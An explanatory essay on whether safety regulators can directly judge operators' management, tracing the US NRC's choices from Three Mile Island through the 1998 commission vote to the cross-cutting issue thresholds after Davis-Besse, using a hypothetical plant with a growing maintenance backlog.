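# Can regulators directly assess how well an organisation manages safety?

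## What does it mean to assess an operator's management directly?

A single accident at a nuclear power station, offshore platform, chemical works, railway or airline can kill many people, and governments usually appoint specialist regulators to oversee these industries. The regulator writes rules, grants licences, inspects, and can order work to stop. The operator, called the licensee in nuclear law, is the organisation that runs the hazardous activity and is legally responsible for its safety.

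Investigators of large accidents often trace the cause past a failed component to the people who decided what to spend, whom to train and which warnings to pursue. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management, not hardware, as Alexander (2004) recounts in *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry*. The safety consultants Berman and Watson (2017) find in *Leadership and Management for Safety* that organisational failings were at the root of most notable recent accidents across high-hazard industries.

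A regulator needs some view of an operator's management, and it can form one in two ways. It can infer this view from results such as events, the state of the equipment and inspection findings, or it can assess management directly by examining leadership, decisions, resources, competence and culture and reaching a judgement on them.

### Why the operator stays responsible

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that publishes nuclear safety standards, gives the licensee prime responsibility for safety throughout a plant's life. Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the licensee cannot delegate that responsibility. It must maintain the necessary skills, train its people, set procedures and verify its equipment, while an independent regulator sets the standards and checks that the licensee meets them.

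Operators are responsible for controlling the risks they create because they know the plant, control the budget and have people on site at all hours. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in *Our role as a regulator* that the fundamental principle of safety law is that those who create risks are best placed to control them. *Reclaiming health* (2011), a review for the British government, endorsed this allocation of responsibility.

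A regulator that started choosing maintenance supervisors or setting shift patterns would blur the operator's responsibility for safety, since the operator could say after an accident that it had done what the regulator wanted. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of Safety Culture in Nuclear Installations* (2013) warns regulators against directly controlling how an operator manages safety, because this could dilute the operator's own sense of responsibility. It also tells regulators to monitor whether the operator's arrangements work and to act when they stop working. Together, these instructions let a regulator judge management but not run it. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an adverse judgement backed by a sanction will change what managers do. This is why Alexander calls safety culture a sensitive topic for regulators.

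### A ladder from results to causes

The evidence open to an inspector forms a ladder, with results at the bottom and causes at the top.

| Rung | What the inspector examines | Route to a view of management |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accidents | Deaths, injuries, explosions, large releases | Inference |
| 2. Precursor events | Leaks, small fires, near misses | Inference |
| 3. Equipment condition | Whether valves, alarms and pumps work | Inference |
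| 4. Compliance | Whether the operator has kept specific rules | Inference |
| 5. Written safety management system | Documented responsibilities, procedures and checks | Borderline |
| 6. The system as practised | How people actually plan, decide and follow up | Direct assessment |
| 7. Safety culture | Shared values and behaviour | Direct assessment |
| 8. Ability of individual managers | Knowledge, skills and attributes | Direct assessment |

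Serious accidents are too rare at any one site to yield a meaningful rate. The usual substitute, the rate of injuries that cost working time, mostly counts falls, trips and vehicle accidents. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) gives the example of Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable injury rate but was managing its explosion hazards badly. Precursor events are more informative because they happen more often. The inquiry into the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery counted several hundred escapes of hazardous material there in one year, enough for managers to see whether the number was rising or falling.

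Ordinary inspections mostly check equipment and compliance. NRC inspectors choose what to sample based on risk, past experience and regulatory requirements, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*. In a 2025 report to Congress, the NRC classed about 99% of findings as having very low safety significance. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announces a 38% cut in baseline inspection hours and fewer documented findings of the lowest significance, citing better plant performance since 2000. Anyone who infers the quality of management from findings will therefore have fewer findings to work with.

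The two methods overlap at the fifth rung, the safety management system, which is the set of documented responsibilities, procedures and checks by which an organisation controls its risks. Managers wrote it, so an inspector who reads it is examining management's own work. But an inspector who only confirms that the documents exist is doing another compliance check. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) warns that audits can stop at verifying that the right systems are in place, without asking whether they work. It adds that after a major incident, senior managers are often surprised to learn that controls they trusted had deteriorated.

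Direct assessment properly begins when the inspector asks whether an operator's arrangements do what its documents say they should. The standard warning against relying on documents is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost to fire in 2006. Its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, had become a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", according to the official inquiry, which Berman and Watson quote. The people compiling it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

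Above that point the NRC's staff drew a distinction in 1998 that is still useful. In a paper for the agency's commissioners, Callan (1998), in *Proposed Options for Assessing the Performance and Competency of Licensee Management*, separated two objects of assessment:

- Management performance is how well the organisation's practices and culture secure safe operation. An assessor looks at things like communication and organisational learning, and asks whether procedures as people carry them out produce reliable equipment, reliable work and compliance.
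- Management competency is whether managers have the knowledge, skills and attributes needed to secure safe operation. Here the assessor looks at the managers, and asks whether they are able to develop and carry out such procedures.

An organisation's performance can differ from the quality of its management, because it also depends on money and on what the manager inherited. Performance may be poor under an able manager who lacks money, or good for years under a mediocre one who took over an organisation that already ran well.

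Safety culture, the shared values and behaviour that determine how much weight safety gets relative to other goals, is part of management performance but is harder to see than the rest. The term entered nuclear regulation after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The IAEA guidance uses a model from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into artefacts (what a visitor sees and hears), espoused values (what people say they support) and basic assumptions (what they take for granted without noticing). Compliance checks cover only the artefacts.

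Culture's place near the top of the ladder is open to argument. Berman and Watson treat it as something that emerges from how an organisation works, and therefore as much an effect as a cause. They note that Britain's nuclear regulator leaves culture out of the four themes it uses to examine management: leadership and governance, decision-making, capable organisation, and learning. Other critics, whom Alexander cites, doubt that a plant's safety culture can be separated from the culture in which it produces power. The ladder is a way of sorting, and causes run in both directions along it.

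### A plant with a growing backlog

A leading indicator is a measure that worsens before safety results do. The usual examples are routine checks, such as the share of safety tests completed on time. Hopkins shows that even the standard guides use the term inconsistently, and draws a more helpful distinction between measures of activity, such as whether a test happened on schedule, and measures of results, such as whether the equipment passed. The two can differ, since an operator can fall behind on testing while every device works, or test on time and find that many devices fail.

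A hypothetical chemical plant that stores flammable gas has had no serious accident in twelve years. Two years ago, 30 of its 1,000 safety-critical maintenance tasks were overdue, and today 180 are. The plant has lost a quarter of its technicians. Head office has frozen hiring and has twice refused the plant manager's requests for replacements. A deputy who is supposed to weigh the risk of each postponed task now signs the forms in batches. No one outside the company knows any of this yet.

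An inspector who looks at accidents finds a clean record. The injury rate may even have improved, since fewer technicians are on the scaffolding. Precursor events are a little more suggestive, since small leaks rose from five last year to seven this year. The rise could be chance, and seven could be an undercount if hurried crews have stopped reporting small leaks.

If an inspector tests 20 gas detectors and 19 work, the result is reassuring about the plant's protection today but doesn't show how long that protection will last. Similarly, a compliance check of 40 maintenance records might turn up seven late tests, each recorded as a minor finding. The plant could clear all seven within a month by taking technicians off other jobs, which would leave the backlog as long as before. To learn about management from these findings, someone would have to ask what the seven late tests had in common.

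The written system looks good because it requires a risk assessment and a new date for every postponement. An inspector who reads only the procedure is probably the most misled.

The inspector learns more by pulling 60 completed postponement forms and finding the same sentence on 52 of them. The deputy explains why, and the inspector traces the problem to the refused staffing requests. At this level, the inspector knows that a control has stopped working and why, and can expect the backlog to keep growing. The forms cannot show whether the habit is confined to maintenance.

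In interviews about culture, technicians might explain that they stopped flagging overdue work because nothing was done about it, and supervisors might cite the twelve quiet years as proof that the plant is safe. Both attitudes would spread well beyond maintenance. But people choose their words carefully in front of a government inspector, and even many interviews can't establish the probability of a gas release.

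The last person to consider is the plant manager, who understands the hazard, knows the size of the backlog and has argued for more staff. This plant would pass a competency assessment confined to the site. But head office made the decision that did the damage, and Callan listed which management positions to assess among the questions the NRC would have to settle first.

Regulators encounter real cases like this plant. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, reported that the backlog of preventive maintenance on permanently installed facilities, counted in hours, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, several safety barriers that had fallen short of the industry's requirements improved. Operators also spent more hours on maintenance in 2024 and 2025 than in earlier years. From these figures alone, a regulator can't tell whether operators were doing the most important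 tasks first or losing control of the workload.

To assess an operator's management directly, someone has to go and see how it runs its maintenance. Havtil (2025) audited maintenance management at Equinor's Gullfaks C platform in spring 2025. It found breaches in follow-up, the maintenance programme, planning and classification, and saw room for improvement in responsibilities and authorities. These findings concern how the system worked in practice, although Havtil classed the breaches as non-conformities. When a regulation requires a management system to work, an inspector can assess management directly and enforce a rule in the same visit.

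An HSE notice to the oil company Apache contains both kinds of evidence. Energy Voice, a trade news outlet, reported that inspectors had found 25,800 hours of overdue safety-critical work across seven North Sea installations, and that Apache had not assessed the risk of more than 6,000 of those hours. The total is the size of the backlog, while the unassessed portion is evidence about how Apache managed it.

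### Four questions that people run together

People arguing about direct assessment tend to mix up four questions: whether anyone can measure management, whether the measure predicts safety, whether the regulator is allowed to act on it, and whether the regulator should. Answering yes to one does not mean the answer to the next is also yes.

Measuring how well an organisation manages safety requires that competent assessors looking at the same organisation would reach the same conclusion. The early nuclear guidance did little to ensure this. Alexander notes that the international advisory group that defined safety culture also supplied 143 questions for evaluating it, but did not explain how to tell from the answers whether a culture was acceptable. The IAEA later rated the accuracy of six ways of overseeing safety culture and gave its top mark only to a dedicated on-site review, which also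 requires the most effort from the regulator. That rating is a qualitative judgement and is not based on a trial.

Assessors could agree perfectly about something that has no bearing on accidents, so their agreement doesn't show that an assessment predicts them. Callan reports that experts at an NRC workshop in August 1997 broadly agreed that management and organisational factors affect how people and hardware perform. Even if they do, a score for those factors this year may not identify the plants that will be in trouble next year.

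Whether a regulator may act depends on its statute and rules. US regulations did not explicitly require the NRC to evaluate a plant's management before licensing the plant, although the agency did have to find the applicant technically qualified. Its lawyers saw significant legal issues in the proposals to enforce standards of management performance or competency. A regulator can often avoid the difficulty by acting on results. Denmark's working environment authority, for example, could order TotalEnergies to carry out safety-critical maintenance without judging its managers. It issued nine such orders for five offshore installations between early 2024 and February 2026, and in one decision raised the possibility of revoking an operating permit, according to the Danish outlet DK Havenergi (2026).

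Even if the answer to the first three questions is yes, the last one remains. Interviews leave inspectors less time for pumps and valves, and a regulator that grades managers takes on some of the responsibility that the law meant to leave with the operator. The case for direct assessment is the invented plant, where a serious problem looked mild to the inspector at every rung below the system as practised. In June 1998 the NRC's commissioners chose to keep inferring the quality of management rather than assess it directly. As Hoyle (1998) recorded in *Staff Requirements*, they also barred the staff from using management performance or competency as an input to leading indicators.

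## Why did the US nuclear regulator choose to infer management quality?

When the NRC's commissioners chose to infer management quality in June 1998, the agency had been judging managers in one way or another for almost twenty years. It had graded plants, sent teams to diagnose the worst of them and kept a public list of those it worried about. Critics of these methods disagreed about whether the NRC paid too much attention to management or too little.

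### Plants, not people

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, worried mainly about hardware failures and pursued safety through design and quality assurance, according to *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's history of reactor regulation. The NRC took over in 1975 and held to the view that it should regulate plants, not people. *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment*, by the agency's historian, Wellock (2021), traces this view to the worry that intrusive oversight would weaken a utility's own sense of responsibility.

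The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 made that position hard to defend, because the NRC itself blamed management more than hardware. Five months earlier, its staff had proposed a two-year trial that would rate each utility on whether it met the rules and avoided reportable events. The accident stopped the trial before it began, and the NRC replaced it with a programme that went further, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP).

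*Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Stello, 1980) described SALP to the commissioners. A board would meet twice a year to discuss each plant. Its members would be the inspectors who knew the plant, their supervisors and the official who handled its licence. They would look at violations, event reports and "technical and management performance, and safety attitudes", then decide whether the NRC should inspect each area of the plant's work more, less or the same amount. A group of senior officials would then check that the boards in different regions were applying similar standards, and separate teams would visit some utilities' head offices to appraise management there.

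In an even more ambitious plan, the licensing staff were writing criteria for the number, background, experience and training of the people a utility needed in management, and intended to measure every licensee against them in 1980. This was a one-off exercise, but it was close to the competency assessment that the NRC found daunting in 1998.

By the 1990s, SALP boards of three managers graded broad areas such as operations, maintenance and engineering every 12 to 24 months. The NRC had by then added two other tools. After the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators in June 1985, senior officials began meeting regularly to discuss the plants that concerned them most (NRC, 1997). They put the worst plants on a Watch List, which brought extra inspections and unwelcome publicity. When a plant seemed to be declining, the NRC could also send a diagnostic evaluation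 team to find out why.

Utilities resented this. In *Near Death*, his slides on the period, Wellock sums up the relationship as "We don't trust you. You don't trust us". He also cites a 1994 report by the consultants Towers Perrin, which called SALP's assessments subjective. NRC staff counted more than 600 specific issues in the report and identified roughly 100 as possible faults in the agency's own programmes.

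The charge of subjectivity had some basis in SALP's design. Stello had tried to guard against it by requiring that inspection results and event reports support each verdict, because an earlier survey had collected anonymous opinions without evidence. But each verdict was still the board's consensus. The board did no statistical analysis of violations, and one of its criteria in every area was the licensee's attitude to safe operation, so a utility could not predict what grade a given record would earn.

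### What the consultants found

In June 1996 the NRC's commissioners asked for indicators that would make Watch List decisions more objective. The staff hired Arthur Andersen, an accounting and consulting firm, which assigned nine people to the work for four months. They read the record of the senior managers' meetings from 1992 to 1996, built a database of 1,700 entries on the factors behind past decisions, interviewed more than 30 people at the NRC and the utilities, and ran a trend model on 109 plants.

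Andersen's consultants presented their results to the commissioners in February 1997, at a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Briefing on Analysis of Quantifying Plant Watch List Indicators* (1997). Nobody they had interviewed thought that any plant was on the watch list by mistake. But the NRC had sometimes been slow to list a plant, and it had treated plants with similar records differently. Officials tended to wait for an event, look back for its causes and find them in management. Ira Goldstein, the Andersen partner in charge, said that warnings appear in four stages: economic stress, weak management, weak operations and finally poor results. The longer a regulator waits, the greater the risk and the more the repair costs. Andersen therefore recommended assessing management effectiveness continuously, as a leading indicator.

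Commissioner Edward McGaffigan had asked the staff about a plant that did badly on Andersen's indicators for a decade but never made the list. They told him that the plant had kept performing poorly but had not had an event. The chairman, Shirley Jackson, worried that an agency that acted in response to events could also overreact to one.

By contrast, Andersen's other main finding was that the meetings were highly subjective, and the consultants urged the NRC to rely more on objective factors. They considered information subjective if two observers could read it quite differently. For example, one official might see a new plant manager as a fresh start, while another might see a novice in nuclear safety. News of reorganisations and improvement plans carried great weight in the meetings, while very few senior managers named performance indicators as a main reason for their decisions.

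Commissioner Kenneth Rogers asked whether the NRC could avoid subjective judgements and still judge management effectiveness. Richard Barrett of the NRC staff replied that plants produce observable signs every day of how well the organisation works, and that inspectors might record those instead of assessing managers' behaviour. This was a sensible answer, and it matches Andersen's view that information can be objective without being a number. Indicators alone were not enough, since they would have missed the problems at two plants that had been on the list.

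At the same meeting, Barrett conceded that the reviewers had "no base truth" about which plants belonged on the list, so they could only compare the NRC's past decisions with written records, hindsight and their own model. Edward Jordan, a senior official, recalled that when the NRC had tried to look at managers' capabilities, the industry had objected to the agency presenting itself as a paragon of management skill, and that the staff had been cautious ever since.

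For a while the NRC followed Andersen's advice anyway. In *Staff Action Plan to Improve the Senior Management Meeting Process*, Callan (1997) promised to develop measures of problem-solving, work processes, management involvement and communication, and start using them in June 1998. Hoyle recorded that the commissioners approved the plan, with comments.

### Millstone, Salem and Cooper

In May 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for a stronger approach. Its report *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) examined three sites with long histories of uncorrected problems.

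In the late 1980s, managers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut feared future competition and decided to save money by running the plant close to the regulatory minimum. They deferred maintenance and let the backlog of repairs grow. In 1993 workers tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix a leak without shutting down the reactor, and eventually made it worse. The NRC's senior inspector on site wanted the reactor shut down, but regional officials saw no regulatory basis for ordering it. The NRC later fined the owner $237,500.

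Senior NRC officials first discussed the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in January 1990. They discussed it seven more times before putting it on the Watch List in January 1997, about a year and a half after the owner had shut down both reactors. The NRC listed 43 technical problems for the owner to solve before restarting, and it had known about 38 of them before the shutdown.

The Cooper plant in Nebraska never went on the list. The NRC had considered it above average throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and so had rarely sent special inspections. When inspectors looked more closely, they found violations up to 20 years old. After the owner shut the plant in 1994, a special NRC team named management as the root cause, citing low standards, poor leadership skills and the wrong corporate vision.

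GAO concluded that the NRC usually commented on management only in retrospect, too late to serve as a warning. Inspection guidance had included an assessment of management until the NRC streamlined inspections in the early 1990s. GAO recommended that inspectors fully document whether licensees were fixing known problems, that the NRC set out the sanctions for failing to fix them, and that it require an assessment of management's competency and performance. GAO accepted that such assessments would need trained assessors and objective criteria. The NRC agreed with the "basic thrust" of the recommendations but said that management was difficult to evaluate.

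The three cases support the first two recommendations much better than the last. GAO chose the sites because they had failed, so its evidence can't show whether an assessor would have told their managers apart from those at sound plants. The NRC also knew about most of the defects for years, so its main failure was that it didn't force the owners to fix them.

The NRC's opinions of managers sometimes made matters worse. Its inspector general found that the staff had waited too long to act at Millstone because reorganisations and new programmes there had reassured them. At Cooper, the NRC issued favourable reports on management practices in early 1995, around the time it allowed the plant to restart, and within months reported serious weaknesses. GAO could fairly reply that these were informal impressions, and that a trained assessor might have asked whether the promised changes were real.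 Still, NRC staff who read the report could conclude that the agency needed firmer rules for acting on broken equipment before it needed better opinions of managers.

### Five options

The staff went on working on the problem. In December 1997 they studied inspection records from eight plants and concluded that they could infer something about management from them. But Callan reported that the result would probably not be a leading indicator, or a comprehensive assessment of management. In March 1998 he offered the commissioners five options:

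1. Inspectors would go on checking operations, equipment and engineering, but the NRC would stop drawing any conclusions about management from what they found.
2. The NRC would go on inferring management performance from inspection results and events. Until then it had done so by informal judgement, and new guidance would make the method more systematic.
3. Specially trained inspectors would carry out targeted inspections of operations and look for specific signs of how well management was performing. The NRC would publish these findings and base its assessment mainly on their number and severity.
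4. The NRC would assess management performance directly. It would define attributes such as safety culture, communication and organisational learning, set an acceptable level for each, write regulations and take enforcement action against plants that fell short.
5. The NRC would assess management competency directly, with enforceable standards for knowledge and skills. This would probably require a special corps of inspectors, and one possible form of it was to license individual managers.

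The staff rated each option on several counts. The costs below add together their estimates for writing rules, preparing guidance and training inspectors.

| Option | Set-up cost | Inspection effort diverted from plant performance | Chance of success | Value as a leading indicator | Openness to scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw no conclusions | Minimal | None | High | Not applicable | Not applicable |
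| 2. Infer, with better guidance | 1 staff-year and $0.5 million | None | High | Low | Low |
| 3. Targeted inspections | 11 staff-years and $0.7 million | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4. Assess performance | 14 staff-years and $2.0 million | High | Medium | High | High |
| 5. Assess competency | 16 staff-years and $2.5 million | High | Low | Unknown | High |

The leading-indicator column shows how much warning an option would add to what the NRC already got from assessing plant performance. "Success" meant putting the option into practice. The staff rated options 4 and 5 lower on this because they were unsure whether they could get new rules adopted and find a technical basis that would withstand challenge. All these ratings were the staff's relative judgements, made without a trial.

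Even so, the staff thought that directly assessing management performance would give the best early warning of all the options in the table, and they gave it a medium chance of success. They gave assessing competency a low chance of success and listed its value as a warning as unknown. GAO had asked for both assessments in a single recommendation, which made it easy to reject them together.

Targeted inspections (option 3) look like the neglected compromise. They needed no new regulation, the staff gave them a high chance of success, and they were expected to give more warning than inference. They also resembled what Barrett had suggested to Rogers a year earlier. But they would have required a large training programme and taken some inspection time away from the plant itself.

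### The vote

None of the four commissioners chose option 3, 4 or 5. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998) summarises how they differed.

Jackson supported option 2 as the staff had written it, including the new guidance. She also wanted a report on whether research had found direct indicators of management performance, safety culture, communication and organisational learning, and a review of the state of the art in assessing competency. Greta Dicus and McGaffigan would approve only the part of option 2 that the staff were already doing. Nils Diaz preferred option 1. He wanted the NRC to stop inferring anything about management and to end all work on direct assessment.

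All four commissioners then agreed on an order that adopted Dicus and McGaffigan's position. It let the staff continue to infer management performance from inspections, routine assessments and event follow-up. The staff had budgeted for developing a systematic method of inference in 1998 and 1999, but, as Hoyle recorded, the commissioners cut off the remaining 1998 money and refused any for 1999 and 2000. The order also kept management out of any leading indicator, and so ended the effort that had followed Andersen's report.

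The commissioners had therefore approved less than option 2, which had already scored low on early warning and openness to scrutiny. The new guidance was meant to replace informal judgement with something more consistent. Without it, the NRC would keep making the kind of inference that had drawn complaints of subjectivity.

Three weeks later the staff raised the closely related question of how to tell whether a plant's workers felt free to raise safety concerns. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Options for Assessing a Licensee's Safety Conscious Work Environment*, described five ways of doing so, from case-by-case inquiries to a survey run by the NRC. This time he recommended continuing the existing approach with better guidance and training, and invited the commissioners to consider giving up independent assessment altogether. On this issue, at least, reluctance to add new assessments went beyond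 the utilities. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had told the NRC that its existing inspection and enforcement were adequate, and so had the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, provided that the NRC enforced its rules rigorously.

### The choice becomes a system

The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed a design for a new oversight process in July 1998, and the NRC's staff presented theirs to the commissioners in January 1999. That March, Travers (1999) listed the problems with the old arrangements in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*. They did not always focus on the most important safety issues, duplicated work, and were often subjective, so outsiders could neither check nor predict the NRC's actions.

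The replacement was the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC planned to test at eight sites from June 1999 and brought in across the industry in 2000. Under it, the operator reports performance indicators, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, and NRC inspectors examine the important aspects of the plant's work that the indicators miss. The inspectors also check the accuracy of the operator's data, which answered one of GAO's complaints. Officials had told GAO that nobody had made a concerted effort to verify the old indicators.

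NRC staff then use a significance determination process to assess how much each inspection finding raises the risk of an accident. They screen out findings that barely matter and analyse the rest more closely. A finding that crosses its threshold counts the same as an indicator that crosses its own. The results go into the Action Matrix, a table whose columns set how closely the NRC supervises each plant. A plant that crosses more serious thresholds gets more inspection and attention from more senior officials, and under the new policy these measures would normally replace fines.

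The design reflects the commissioners' choice because it sets no separate threshold for management. If a manager signs off postponed maintenance without reading the forms, this affects the plant's standing only once the neglect shows up in an indicator or in a finding with a measurable effect on risk. As it introduced the new method, the NRC suspended SALP, and *Recommendations Regarding the Senior Management Meeting Process* (Travers, 1999) proposed abolishing the Watch List.

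Some commenters on the design asked what would happen if a plant had many small problems that together pointed to a large one, but none serious enough to cross a threshold. Travers replied that the staff would keep recording such problems and that NRC researchers were studying whether it was feasible to analyse their combined risk. This left the question unresolved, even though weak management was most likely to appear as a build-up of small problems.

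### Was it the right decision?

The commissioners gave no reasons in their order, but the evidence they had supports a good case for it. The Millstone, Salem and Cooper plants had deteriorated while the NRC waited for managers to keep their promises. Fixed thresholds would make it harder for officials to be patient with a persuasive new plant manager. They would also let a utility see what it had done wrong and the public see whether the NRC had responded. Utilities wanted this, and *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach* (1999), GAO testimony to Congress, records that public interest groups had also criticised the NRC's enforcement as subjective for many years.

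In 1998 the NRC also could not show that two assessors would agree in their judgement of a plant's managers, and it would have needed that evidence to defend a penalty. It had no agreed standard of acceptable management and few staff trained to apply one. It had funded years of research on organisational factors but still had no usable measure. Wellock attributes the end of that research to both inconclusive results and industry resistance.

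Critics think the NRC asked for the wrong kind of proof. The essay *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety*, which draws on Wellock's history, argues that the agency would accept evidence about organisations only if it could measure the organisational factors and include them in its calculations of accident risk. NRC engineers dismissed a staff psychologist's methods as "fluffy", and the industry opposed any assessment it found intrusive. According to the essay, the NRC's attachment to numbers and the industry's influence left the agency almost unable to oversee safety culture.

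The essay is right that sound evidence need not be numerical, and Barrett had told the commissioners much the same in 1997. But evidence that satisfies a sociologist may still be too easily contested to support a penalty. This is a strong objection to options 4 and 5, which relied on enforcement, but a much weaker one to option 3 or to using what inspectors learned about management to decide where to inspect next.

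The commissioners also stopped work that might have settled the question, which is harder to defend. Andersen, GAO and the NRC's own staff had all told them that judging management could give earlier warning than judging results, but none had tested the claim. Jackson's proposed report would have committed the NRC only to reviewing existing research. Without it, the agency entered the new system with no programme to check whether its inferences about management were sound. It had to reconsider after workers at Davis-Besse found in 2002 that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel.

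## Do inspection findings reveal weak management in time?

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found acid damage that had built up while NRC inspectors were visiting routinely. Operators of reactors like this one dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks onto steel and dries, the acid left behind can corrode the metal. McKenna (2023) recounts in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* that investigators named weaknesses in the plant's safety culture as the root cause.

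An NRC task force reported on the lessons from Davis-Besse in September 2002. The causes it discussed included the lack of a questioning attitude and problems with the plant's safety conscious work environment, the NRC's term for a workplace where people can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. NRC inspectors already had guidance for examining that environment and the plant's programme for handling employees' concerns, and they had used it there without noticing anything wrong.

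Corrosion that deep takes years, so the failure was partly due to the older methods that the NRC had just abandoned. But the Reactor Oversight Process had been running for almost two years by then and had not exposed the problem either.

### What the commissioners ordered in 2004

In July 2004 the NRC's staff gave the commissioners a long list of possible responses. The most ambitious, which the staff did not recommend, was a new inspection process for assessing safety culture systematically, with further action if inspectors found problems. The staff asked permission to explore several others, including an assessment process developed with the industry and criteria for stepping in when a plant's culture was already declining and the operator had failed to act.

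The commissioners rejected all three in August. They chose to build on the oversight process's three existing cross-cutting areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and the safety conscious work environment. These are called cross-cutting because a weakness in any of them can affect every part of a plant's work. The commissioners told the staff to connect these areas more closely to safety culture and to train inspectors to recognise it. If a plant's performance had already fallen far enough, the staff also had to decide whether its safety culture needed a specific evaluation.

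The order also barred the staff from surveying plant workers. The staff were to rely on inspectors' observations and other indicators the NRC already had, and to develop tools to make findings more objective. This was consistent with the 1998 decision, but it was an odd response to Davis-Besse, where inspectors had missed, among other things, whether workers felt able to speak up. The commissioners wanted earlier warnings from much the same evidence as before, although a survey would have given the NRC evidence that did not depend on what inspectors happened to write down.

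### How a finding becomes a warning

The NRC gives each inspection finding and performance indicator a colour for its safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. The colours decide a plant's column in the Action Matrix. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter that inspectors now follow, sets out the columns like this:

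| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is Green, apart from any White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine ("baseline") inspection only |
| 2 | One or more other White results | Also inspects the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Inspects more broadly, and may ask for a culture assessment if the operator overlooked a cultural cause |
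| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Inspects in depth, examines safety culture and obtains written commitments |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will run the plant safely | Orders a shutdown |

Almost all findings are Green and leave a plant in Column 1, however many there are. The procedure that the NRC introduced in 2006 was a way to learn something from them anyway. It worked in five steps:

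1. An inspector identifies a shortcoming in the operator's work and decides that it is more than minor, which makes it a finding.
2. The inspector works out what contributed most to the shortcoming and, where one fits, attaches a label called a cross-cutting aspect. Each aspect belongs to one of the three areas and names a more specific weakness, such as poor decision-making.
3. Twice a year, the NRC's regional office counts how many findings from the past four quarters have the same aspect.
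4. If there are four or more, and regional officials have concerns about the operator's ability to deal with the problem, they declare a "substantive cross-cutting issue".
5. The NRC tells the operator in its assessment letter and follows up. If the issue persists, it can ask the operator to have its safety culture assessed.

A declared issue does not move the plant to another column. Its purpose is to get the operator to act before something worse happens.

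Suppose a nuclear plant loses some of its maintenance staff. Over the next year, inspectors write up five Green findings. Crews tested two valves late, although both passed. A temporary repair used up some of a pump's spare capacity, but the pump could still do its job. An engineer skipped part of a calculation, which turned out not to matter. A battery charger failed because the crew had postponed its overhaul. The inspectors decide that all five happened mainly because managers had not provided enough people, so they give them the same aspect.

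Under the 2006 rule, five findings are enough to meet the numerical threshold, but the regional office must also decide whether it trusts the operator to fix the problem. If the plant manager presents a convincing plan to hire technicians, officials can decide not to declare an issue. The commissioners had wanted to get away from this kind of judgement in 1998, but it was still part of the procedure.

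In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold from four findings to six, so the same five findings would no longer reach it. It also added a second route based on the total for a whole area: 20 findings in human performance, or 12 in finding and fixing problems. Reaching any of these numbers creates only a "theme". The NRC declares an issue when the theme appears in three consecutive reviews. Reviews take place every six months and each covers a year, so the first and third don't overlap. Under the six-finding threshold, the plant would therefore need at least twelve findings with the same aspect over two years, where four in one year had once been enough.

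### Why the NRC raised the threshold

The NRC changed the rule after a 2014 review rated the original programme poorly. The reviewers found no correlation between a plant having a declared issue and its performance in the Action Matrix. Some operators had several issues over several review periods and did not seem to take meaningful action. The reviewers also thought that a threshold of four was too low, because an operator could reach it before having time to respond.

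The lack of correlation does not necessarily mean the warnings failed. If a warning works, the operator fixes the problem and the plant does not decline, so even a perfectly effective programme might show no correlation. McKenna notes that nobody can tell how many operators acted in time because of a warning. But the cases where operators ignored repeated warnings are harder to reconcile with an effective programme.

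NRC staff set the new thresholds using findings from 2009 to 2013, aiming to pick out the plants that were unusual in those years. Green findings then fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, largely because the NRC had changed how inspectors decided whether a problem was more than minor, but the thresholds stayed the same. By March 2023, the NRC had not declared any issues in human performance or in finding and fixing problems since the 2015 change.

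The NRC's own analysis concluded that the drop in findings could not readily be put down to better performance by operators or to improvements in safety culture, although some of its staff saw the drop as evidence that plants were better run. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, gives figures consistent with the agency's analysis. Problems that become apparent without an inspector looking for them, for example when equipment fails, fell by 25% to 50% over about 20 years. Findings that depend on an inspector noticing something and judging it worth reporting fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020, then rose again.

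King also reports that NRC regions had long differed in how many Green findings they wrote, with the gap at its widest in 2013. New guidance and training later narrowed the gap. So whether a plant crossed the original thresholds depended partly on how strict its local inspectors were. A second internal review, in 2020, concluded that the raised thresholds might have made the programme less responsive to signs of trouble.

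### Do the counts predict anything?

In January 2022, the NRC assigned a team to review how well its oversight process dealt with safety culture. This was the NRC's most thorough test of its method and the first full review since 2006. The team used data from 2007 to 2021, along with inspection reports, workers' allegations and feedback from inspectors.

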